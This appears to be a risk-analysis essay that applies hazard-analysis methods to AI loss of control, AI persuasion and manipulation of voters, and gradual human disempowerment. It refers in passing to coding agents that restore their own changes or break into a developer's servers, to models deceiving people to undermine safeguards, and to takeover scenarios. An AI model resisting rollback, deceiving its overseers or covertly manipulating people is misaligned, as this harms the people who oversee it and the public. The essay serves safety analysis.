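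To decide whether losing control is a loss or a hazard, analysts could ask stakeholders whether they would still object to it if they knew that nothing else bad would follow. Most executives would probably not object to losing detailed control of their code under that condition, which makes it a hazard. Many people would object to a country permanently losing the ability to govern itself, even under a kind and competent machine, which makes that a loss. Stakeholders who answer differently will have different lists of losses, as Barrett and Baum's tree of superintelligence catastrophe showed.

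Listing a hazard as a loss also makes practical sense when nobody knows how often it leads to harm. American nuclear regulators faced a similar choice over core damage in 1998, but they had models linking it to public harm. Nobody has a tested model linking loss of control over a company's code to deaths, so a cautious developer might reasonably treat losing that control as unacceptable in itself.

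### What the choice changes in later steps

Suppose an AI company's coding agent maintains software that hospitals use for patient records. The agent makes a series of changes, and for two days nobody can undo them.

| Step | If losing control is a loss | If losing control is a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| State the losses | Losing control of the software joins the list | The list has deaths, injuries and damage |
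| Identify hazards | Conditions that could cost people control, such as excess permissions | Losing control, plus dangerous conditions in which people keep control |
| Justify each hazard | Show that it could end in losing control | Show that it could end in death, injury or damage |
| Set requirements | Keep control, and regain it if lost | Keep control, and prevent deaths if it is lost |
| Judge the two days | A loss has occurred | A loss occurs only if someone is hurt or something is damaged |

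The two choices differ most in the requirements they produce. If the loss is death, the analysts have a reason to ask hospitals to keep paper records of drug allergies, which would protect patients while engineers tried to regain control of the software. An analysis that treated losing control as the loss would have no reason to require these records, because they don't help restore control. Leveson and Thomas recommend that analysts write requirements for any hazard that protect people after it has occurred. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone must detect it and keep them from colliding.

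The hazard reading also covers accidents where nobody loses control. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to delete old records, and the agent complies, deleting the allergy records of current patients. The engineer could halt or reverse the deletion at any moment, but a patient dies before anyone notices. Analysts who listed deaths as losses would look for causes of this accident, while analysts who listed only losing control could miss it.

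Treating loss of control as a loss works better when the harm is remote or hard to imagine, because analysts don't have to describe how losing control could lead to a listed harm. If they treat it as a hazard, they have to drop it when they can't think of how it could cause such a harm, even though it might.

The eight hazards in the coding-agent study would also need rearranging if losing control became a hazard. Most of them would become sub-hazards, which Leveson and Thomas derive by asking what people need to control to prevent the main hazard. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, the answers are deceleration, acceleration and steering. For a developer that can no longer halt or reverse its agent's changes, they might be permissions, checks on new code and the means of rollback.

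### L-6 and H-4 under the Handbook's rules

L-6 follows the rule that a loss should not name a specific cause. It doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover a software fault that locked engineers out of the company's servers. It does less well on the rule against naming components, because it names the codebase and infrastructure, which are parts of the system under study. Naming them matters because Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control also includes evaluation and deployment. If an agent came to decide which models the company released while engineers kept full control of the code, that would fit the definition but arguably not L-6.

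The scope of L-6 is also unclear. If criminals seized the company's servers, humans would still control them, so on a literal reading no loss would have occurred. "Human" presumably means the company's authorised staff. The phrase "agency or control" covers two things, one of which can be lost without the other, and neither has a threshold. The date test is the hardest to meet, because Carlucci and colleagues expect the conditions for this loss to develop gradually, perhaps without any dramatic failure.

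H-4, "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed ...", has more serious problems, because the rules for hazards are stricter. A hazard should describe a condition of the whole system, but H-4 is about one set of components. It is closer to a cause of a hazard, just as a weak brake is a cause of a car coming too close to a wall.

"Do not match" is also ambiguous. A weak model in a very strict test environment has safeguards that do not match its capabilities, and nobody would call that dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues clearly mean safeguards that are too weak, since the requirement they derive from H-4 is that safeguards match *or exceed* the model's capabilities. But safeguards are strong enough only if they would prevent the losses, so the hazard comes close to saying that the system is unsafe because it is not safe enough, which is the kind of circular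 wording the Handbook warns against. "Actual capabilities" are also hard to establish, because tests show only what a model has done so far.

The Handbook's aircraft hazard avoids these problems by referring to an existing standard, the minimum separation between aircraft. H-4 could do the same if it read "the company runs a model with fewer safeguards than its standard requires for the model's tested capabilities". Auditors could check this from records. The standard might be too low, but an aviation authority can also set the wrong separation distance.

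### Rewriting L-6 as a measurable condition

Leveson and Thomas show how to write a measurable condition before anyone knows the right number. In one of their requirements, an aircraft must begin to slow within "TBD seconds" of landing, where TBD means that engineers will determine the figure later. L-6 could take the same form:

*An AI agent has changed the company's code or infrastructure, an authorised employee has ordered staff to undo the change, and it is still in effect T hours later.*

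This wording does well on all four tests. Logs would show the change, the order and whether the change was still in effect. The date is T hours after the order. The wording names no cause, so it covers an agent that restores its changes, a missing backup, and staff who lack permissions. It also specifies whose orders and whose systems count. If agents broke into a developer's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, whether the wording applied would depend on how long engineers took to undo the changes, not on how much access the agents had gained.

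The value of T depends on how soon a change could do harm. Suppose the company sends its code to customers every 24 hours, and an agent makes a bad change just after one release. If staff typically notice such a change after 15 hours, they have 24 − 15 = 9 hours to undo it, so T should be at most 9. If the company released code every hour, T would be 1 − 15 = −14 hours, so no order could come in time, and the company would have to detect changes faster or release code less often.

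Since T comes from the time available to prevent some other harm, the rewritten L-6 is a hazard rather than a loss. It describes a state inside the company's boundary that engineers can prevent, and it matters because of what could happen next. Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control also describes a hazard, since it refers to the time needed to prevent serious harm. They call loss of control a "state", the word the Handbook uses for hazards.

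The rewriting also loses some of what L-6 covered. Carlucci and colleagues' definition includes the ability to audit changes, but staff cannot order the removal of a change that they cannot find or understand. Like the wording about the failed stop order, this wording misses cases in which people depend on the system too much to give the order. It also covers cases it shouldn't. If an engineer's typing error breaks the rollback tool for two days, the condition may be met, although Carlucci and colleagues would exclude an ordinary bug that did not contribute to a wider loss of control. If the wording excluded such bugs, investigators would have to settle the cause before they could say whether the loss had occurred.

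The largest omission is agency. Suppose the company's agents propose each quarter's projects, and managers approve them because they can no longer judge the alternatives. Every order to undo a change works within minutes, so the rewritten condition is never met. But the managers have stopped setting the company's goals, which is half of what Chin and colleagues mean by control. An analyst could keep the measurable condition as a hazard and list "people at the company no longer decide what it does" as the loss. That loss would do badly on the date test, because the managers signed every approval and could not say in which quarter they last decided for themselves.

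## Harmful manipulation: where persuasion becomes a loss

An AI system can change people's decisions by persuading them, without disobeying anyone. Campaigners, charities and advertisers try to persuade people every day, and few people would count their success as a loss. Analysts who want to include AI persuasion among their losses therefore have to separate the changes of mind that harm people from those that don't. The European Commission and Google DeepMind have each published a definition of harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk until 2025.

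### The EU Code and Google DeepMind's capability level

The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, describes the risk as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. According to the Code, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

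"Distortion" is the hardest word for the verdict test because it implies an undistorted belief, which the Code does not describe. Suppose a chatbot convinces a million people that a planned tax cut will lengthen hospital waiting times. Whether observers say it informed or misled those people will depend on whether they think the claim is true. The Code also gives no number for "large populations". It names three means of influence, which is a problem for the cause test because an AI that blackmailed a judge would arguably be using none of them. The loss could belong either to the people whose beliefs changed or to everyone who lives under the government they elect.

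The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the category but called its framing "too vague", particularly on electoral integrity and civic participation. It also complained that risks to democracy appear only under harmful manipulation, but another appendix of the Code includes democratic processes in a long list of examples. More examples would help developers know where to look but would not settle what counts as distortion.

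Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead uses capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and if additional harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected as a result. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this level in September 2025, and the current version, from April 2026, still labels it exploratory.

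The level's definition does not list the high-stakes contexts or give a figure for "severe". It also describes what a model can do, so one could reach the level before it had manipulated anyone, just as a model can reach OpenAI's biology tiers before anyone makes a weapon. DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model, so the level does not squarely cover a model that manipulates its own overseers. DeepMind argues against costlier security for models at this level partly because the harm would come more slowly, but slow harm is also harder to assign a date to.

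DeepMind does settle one point that the Code leaves open. A footnote explains that "additional" harm means additional to a baseline without generative AI.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its 2023 beta framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also bans political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigates influence operations.

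OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The most likely is severity, because the framework measures it in deaths and economic damage, and a manipulated election has no obvious equivalent in either. Persuasion may also fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since voters can usually remove a government at the next election. It may fail on novelty too, because governments ran influence campaigns long before 2021, the framework's example of a baseline year. It is less clear whether persuasion fails on measurability, because researchers can measure it well, but OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm.

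Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks OpenAI left persuasion out because it sees the present dangers as "mundane and reversible", and he doubts they will stay that way. He also objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a research category, its label for risks that need more study. He reports that output from OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

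His criticism is fair about voters but less so about the people who guard AI systems. One of OpenAI's research categories, long-range autonomy, includes successful social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up access. Another covers models that deceive people to undermine safeguards. The framework would therefore cover a model that tricked an engineer into revealing a password, but not one that manipulated two million voters.

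European rules have since brought the subject back, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers manipulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework that August, after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

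### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online platforms, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Robert Noggle instead faults the manipulator's aim, which is to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong, for example by causing a false belief or an exaggerated fear.

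Suppose a companion chatbot, clearly labelled as an AI funded by a political party, tells a lonely user that it will be heartbroken if she votes for the other side. She sees exactly what it is doing, feels guilty anyway and changes her vote. On the first account the chatbot has not manipulated her, because it hid nothing, but on Noggle's account the party has, because it designed the chatbot to make her feel guilt that the situation does not call for.

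The accounts also conflict in the opposite case, where an AI poses as a neighbour and gives the same user accurate, relevant facts about a candidate's record. The influence is partly hidden because she does not know who is talking to her or why. But the facts improve her reasoning about the vote, and the only false belief she forms is that she is talking to a neighbour.

The Code's wording is compatible with both accounts. It emphasizes influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect", but does not require the influence to be hidden. An analyst could pick one account, or treat "covert influence" and "influence through false beliefs or misplaced emotions" as two separate losses, as engineers do with the different ways a doorbell can fail. Either choice would remove the ambiguity, but supporters of the two candidates would still disagree about whether the candidate's victory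 was bad, however much they knew about the chatbot.

### What the experiments measured

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

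The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, street fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
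|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims.

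Participants were also poor at noticing when a partner misled them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied. Analysts who relied on complaints to detect manipulation would therefore miss most of it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

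Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters chat with a model that argued for one of the candidates in the upcoming 2024 American presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced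 larger shifts.

These studies measure persuasion, whether or not it is manipulative. Google DeepMind (2026) tried to study manipulation by measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work. It randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. This design matches the company's capability level more closely because it includes a baseline without AI.

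### How far a changed attitude is from harm to a society

None of the outcomes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is a harm. Agreeing with a policy proposal hurts nobody, and a donation to Save the Children is presumably good. Researchers cannot ethically try to swing a real election, so they measure the ability to persuade, which someone could use for good or ill.

Several things have to happen before that ability can change a government. The person has to have the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes unless a researcher paid them. The new attitude has to last until polling day. It also has to change the person's vote, which a move from 20 to 30 on an agreement scale may not do. Earlier research by some of the same team found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense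 conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action.

Some of these steps could also make the effect larger. People may talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Persuading a few officials, or the people who audit an AI system, might do more damage than persuading a million voters. On balance, the experiments are better evidence that AI could cause such harm than of how often it would.

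### An election with a margin of 100,000 votes

Suppose that in an election with 10 million votes, candidate A beats candidate B by 5,050,000 to 4,950,000, a margin of 100,000. During the campaign, an AI system talked to 2 million voters on A's behalf. Each vote that it switched from B to A changed the margin by two, because B lost a vote and A gained one. About 50,000 switched votes would therefore account for the whole margin:

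100,000 ÷ 2 = 50,000

50,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2.5 percent of the people reached

Now suppose that studies of the campaign put its effect somewhere between 1 and 4 percent.

| Share of people reached who switched | Votes switched | Result without the AI campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | A wins by 60,000 |
| 2% | 40,000 | A wins by 20,000 |
| 2.5% | 50,000 | A tie |
| 3% | 60,000 | B wins by 20,000 |
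| 4% | 80,000 | B wins by 60,000 |

If an analyst wrote "AI changed the result" at the top of a fault tree, nobody could tell whether that event had occurred. The calculation also simplifies the problem in the analyst's favour. If the campaign persuaded B's supporters to stay at home, each of them would change the margin by only one vote, and the AI would have needed to affect 5 percent of the people it reached.

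Better research would help only a little. To measure the effect to within half a percentage point, researchers would need to compare the votes of roughly 77,000 people the campaign contacted with those of 77,000 people it had left out at random. The campaign would have had to set up that comparison in advance, and because the ballot is secret, the researchers would have to trust what people told them. Even then, if they found an effect of 2.4 percent, the true value could be on either side of the line.

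So far the problem is a lack of evidence, which is not a fault in the wording. The effect has one true value that nobody knows, so an analyst who thought every value between 1 and 4 percent equally likely could reasonably put the probability of the top event at 50 percent.

The baseline poses a different problem. Suppose everyone knew that the AI had switched exactly 3 percent, or 60,000 votes, and that human canvassers would have been half as effective.

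- If A's party would otherwise have run no campaign among these voters, the AI changed the result, because 60,000 is more than 50,000.
- If canvassers would have reached the same 2 million people, they would have switched 30,000 votes. The AI added only another 30,000 and did not change the result.
- If canvassers would have reached 200,000 people, they would have switched 3,000 votes. The AI added 57,000 and did change the result.

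DeepMind's baseline "without generative AI" excludes the AI campaign but does not specify which of these three worlds would have replaced it. The third is the most realistic for many parties, because two million 14-minute conversations would take about 467,000 hours, or more than 2,300 canvassers working five 40-hour weeks. In that case, the AI matters mostly because it can hold so many conversations at once, and less because of its skill in each one.

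### Many small effects and one result

Nobody in the example suffered much. Each of the 2 million people had a conversation, and at most one in 25 changed their vote. The loss exists only in the total, so an analyst has to decide what to add together.

Suppose six groups, each with its own AI, campaign for A without coordinating, and each switches 12,000 votes. Together they switch 72,000, and A wins because of them. If any one group had not campaigned, the other five would still have switched 60,000, enough for A to win. Investigators who examined the groups one at a time would therefore correctly conclude that no single group had changed the result. A fault tree can represent this case, because any five of the six campaigns form a minimal cut set.

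Effects can also cancel. If B's party uses AI to switch 72,000 votes back, the result is the same as if neither side had used it. An analyst whose top event is "AI changed the result" would record no loss, although the two campaigns might have deceived millions of people. Whether a campaign counted as a loss would also depend more on how close the election was than on what the campaign did. With a margin of 10,000 votes, the AI would have to switch only one in 400 of the people it reached. With a margin of 2 million, it would have to switch half of them, so a campaign that lied to all of them would almost certainly not count.

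### Defining the hazard by reach

One reply is to leave the loss loose and define the hazard precisely. An election regulator might word it this way:

*AI-run accounts that conceal who operates them have exchanged messages with more than N voters in the three months before an election.*

Investigators with the accounts' records could agree on whether this had happened and on what date the total passed N, without knowing how anyone voted. The Code already points in this direction by listing a model's reach among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, and the number of users among the possible sources of one.

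N has to come from somewhere. With the reasoning of the election example, it is the margin divided by twice the effect:

N = margin ÷ (2 × share of people reached who switch)

For a margin of 100,000 votes, N is 1.25 million if the effect is 4 percent and 5 million if it is 1 percent. For a margin of 10,000 and an effect of 4 percent, N is only 125,000. A regulator does not know the margin of the next election, but could use past margins to choose a cautiously low N. The calculation is much weaker than the one behind the core damage guideline, because nobody has measured the effect of a covert AI campaign on real votes.

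The hazard also does not cover some routes to the same harm. A party could run an openly partisan chatbot that invents statistics. A company whose general assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people could make its answers favour one side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The Code's "high-stakes decision-makers" may be a single minister or judge, in which case a threshold based on the number of people reached makes no sense. Analysts would need a separate hazard for each of these, such as an AI adviser whose operator has given it undisclosed instructions to favour one side of an official's decision.

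A more basic objection is that in STPA a hazard must lead to a loss in the worst case, and the worst case here is again an election that AI has swung. An analyst can avoid this by listing a different loss, "voters do not know who is trying to persuade them". Stakeholders can find that unacceptable in itself, much as many countries require campaigns to disclose their spending without asking whether the money changed the result. This loss does better on the verdict test and does not depend on the margin. But it covers only hidden influence, so it leaves out the openly labelled chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty. It would also include a dissident's anonymous AI campaign against a dictator, and whether that is a loss depends on which side the analyst supports.

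The regulator's version is still the better place to start, because it gives engineers and investigators something to look for before the votes are counted. It is harder to apply than it looks, because a social media platform can see the accounts but may not know that an AI runs them, while an AI developer can see the messages its model writes but not who receives them. A campaign that spread 2 million conversations evenly over five models and five platforms would reach only 400,000 people through each, below an N of 1.25 million. No single company could tell that the campaign had passed the threshold, so someone would have to combine records from several.

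## Epistemic autonomy and gradual disempowerment: losses without a clear date

People could hand over their judgement to AI a little at a time, over decades, so the resulting losses might have no clear date. A manipulated election, by contrast, can be dated to the day officials count the votes. One gradual loss might be that of epistemic autonomy, a person's or a society's ability to form beliefs by its own reasoning and from sources it can check. Another is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. Stix and colleagues left gradual disempowerment off their severity graph.

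### Relying on an expert one cannot check

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can rely on others and still think for herself. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and he mocked people who let a book understand things for them and a doctor choose their diet. Linda Zagzebski is more permissive in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that a person can govern her own beliefs and still take some on authority, if careful reflection gives her reason to think the authority is more likely than she is to get the answer right.

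Suppose an oncologist tells a patient that one drug will work better than another on her tumour. She can't read the scan or assess the clinical trials, but she knows the hospital has a good record, and a doctor elsewhere agrees. On a strict reading of Kant's standard, she has let someone else think for her. On Zagzebski's account she is still autonomous, and ignoring the oncologist and guessing would not make her more autonomous.

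A strict standard that counts any dependence on others as a loss of epistemic autonomy would leave almost nobody autonomous. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. By that standard, scientists would have lost their autonomy long before chatbots existed.

A better candidate is losing the ability to tell when trust is misplaced. People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still look at the expert's record and financial interests, and check whether independent experts agree. If the same AI model read a patient's scan, gave the second opinion and compiled the hospital's success rates, the patient would have no independent check left. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect a similar problem in government, where officials reviewing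 an AI system's decisions may need yet more AI to understand them.

Researchers could measure this ability separately from reliance. Suppose an AI gives Ana and Ben the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Ana accepts all of them, while Ben accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones.

Ana: 100% of right answers − 100% of wrong answers = 0 points

Ben: 95% of right answers − 20% of wrong answers = 75 points

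Ben relies on the AI for 80 of his 100 beliefs and can still judge its answers, while Ana cannot. Ana's score of zero does not show that she has lost this ability, because she may never have had it. To show a loss, researchers would need to have tested her before she started using the AI.

### What studies of reliance have measured

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that might lead users to believe something false about the world, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. An AI model rated this potential as severe for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked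 on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 7,700 conversations. The rates measure only the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed beforehand or did afterwards. Even if raters agreed perfectly about the text of a conversation, they would have to know what the user would have valued without the chatbot to know that a value judgement was not her own.

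Experiments give clearer evidence, because researchers can test what people can still do without the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use an ordinary chatbot while practising mathematics. Those students did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In an Anthropic experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one.

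Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found a growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

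All these skills belong to individuals, who could probably relearn them. Losing a skill may also be acceptable if the AI is better at it and always available. The studies therefore support the claim that reliance can erode people's skills, but they provide little evidence on whether a whole society could lose the ability to judge the information AI gives it.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

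Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a society-wide loss might happen without any sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system seeking power. Their argument has six steps:

1. People live within large systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, which at present give them roughly what they want.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
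3. As AI does more of that work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

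The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to answer to them less, which supports the direction of the argument. This is only a partial test, because oil states still need people to work as police officers and officials.

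Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. Their quality of life may never fall below today's, but Kulveit and colleagues still count the result as an enormous loss of human potential. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

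The difference matters when defining a top event. Observers could agree that people were going hungry and roughly when it began, but they could easily disagree about whether and when relative disempowerment had occurred, because everyone would be comfortable. The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the permanent loss of influence as the catastrophe, whereas the sixth step emphasizes survival more. An analyst would have to choose one or draw a tree for each.

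### Collapse after a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

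Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

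For Kasirzadeh, both kinds of risk end in extinction or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover, and only the route differs. The loss she describes is therefore easier to date than the one in Kulveit and colleagues, who need no trigger and describe no collapse of the systems themselves. In their account, the economy and the state may keep working very well for purposes that are no longer people's own.

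A fault tree could represent Kasirzadeh's scenario with an AND gate joining a weakened society and a trigger. Suppose that a cyberattack of this size has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year. If a resilient society had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing after one, and a weakened society a 1 in 10 chance, the yearly risks would be:

Resilient: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Weakened: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

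The risk rises a hundredfold without any change in the chance of an attack. The date of the blackout is therefore easy to find but not very useful, because most of the damage that engineers and governments could have prevented happened earlier. The same was true of the bank that stopped checking its agent's work. "Unrecoverable" is also as hard to confirm at the time as "impossible" in the definitions of loss of control.

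Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks but describes every risk by a hazard, an event and a consequence. He considers loss of autonomy as well as physical and financial harm. The three-part format suits Kasirzadeh's blackout well, but for relative disempowerment an analyst would have to invent the event.

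### The objections and how well the replies answer them

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her example shows that trouble can spread quickly, but most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is not evidence that the damage would be permanent.

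Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. He argues that people who lose their livelihoods to a machine have repeatedly fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, and thinks a trend toward disempowerment could branch or reverse.

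This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, though slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states with AI-run police and armies could stop protests before they had any effect. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His point does complicate the date test, because a country might cross a threshold in one decade and cross back in the next.

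In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the companies and data centres, and AI advisers could invest their money for them. The critic sees no reason why the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if their AI systems did as they wished, and thinks a small group is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The critic guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned and all people lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

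Kulveit replies that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over how much it collects or how the government spends it. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and if AI produces most culture, it will shape what owners want. Another participant answers that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. This answer weakens the analogy more than the argument, which requires only that a title can outlast the power behind it.

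The disagreement also shows that the definition of the loss doesn't specify who must be disempowered. If 1,000 people kept control of everything and 8 billion had none, "humanity" would not be disempowered on a literal reading, but most people would presumably regard that outcome as a loss too. An analyst could avoid the problem by defining the loss as most adults in a named country being unable to influence the decisions that govern their lives.

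The critic also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, went further and suggested that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Measurements of land or income can't settle whether that decline was a loss, because the answer depends on whether one takes the aristocrats' point of view.

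Finally, the critic thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, unlike a sudden takeover. This is true only if people recognise the problem in time and can still act when they do. That would require a threshold, which neither gradual account gives. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of her critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper, and Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as a question for research.

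### A threshold on a trend

An analyst can give a gradual loss a date by choosing a measure and a cut-off. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the proportion of popular content created by people, and the complexity of legislation. The analyst might, for example, define the loss as labour's share falling below 50 percent.

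If the share started at 60 percent and fell by one percentage point a year, it would reach 50 percent after 10 years and 30 percent after 30. Nothing in the argument explains why either figure should be the limit, so analysts who agreed about every fact could still give dates 20 years apart. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty:

Uncertainty in the date = error in the measure ÷ change per year

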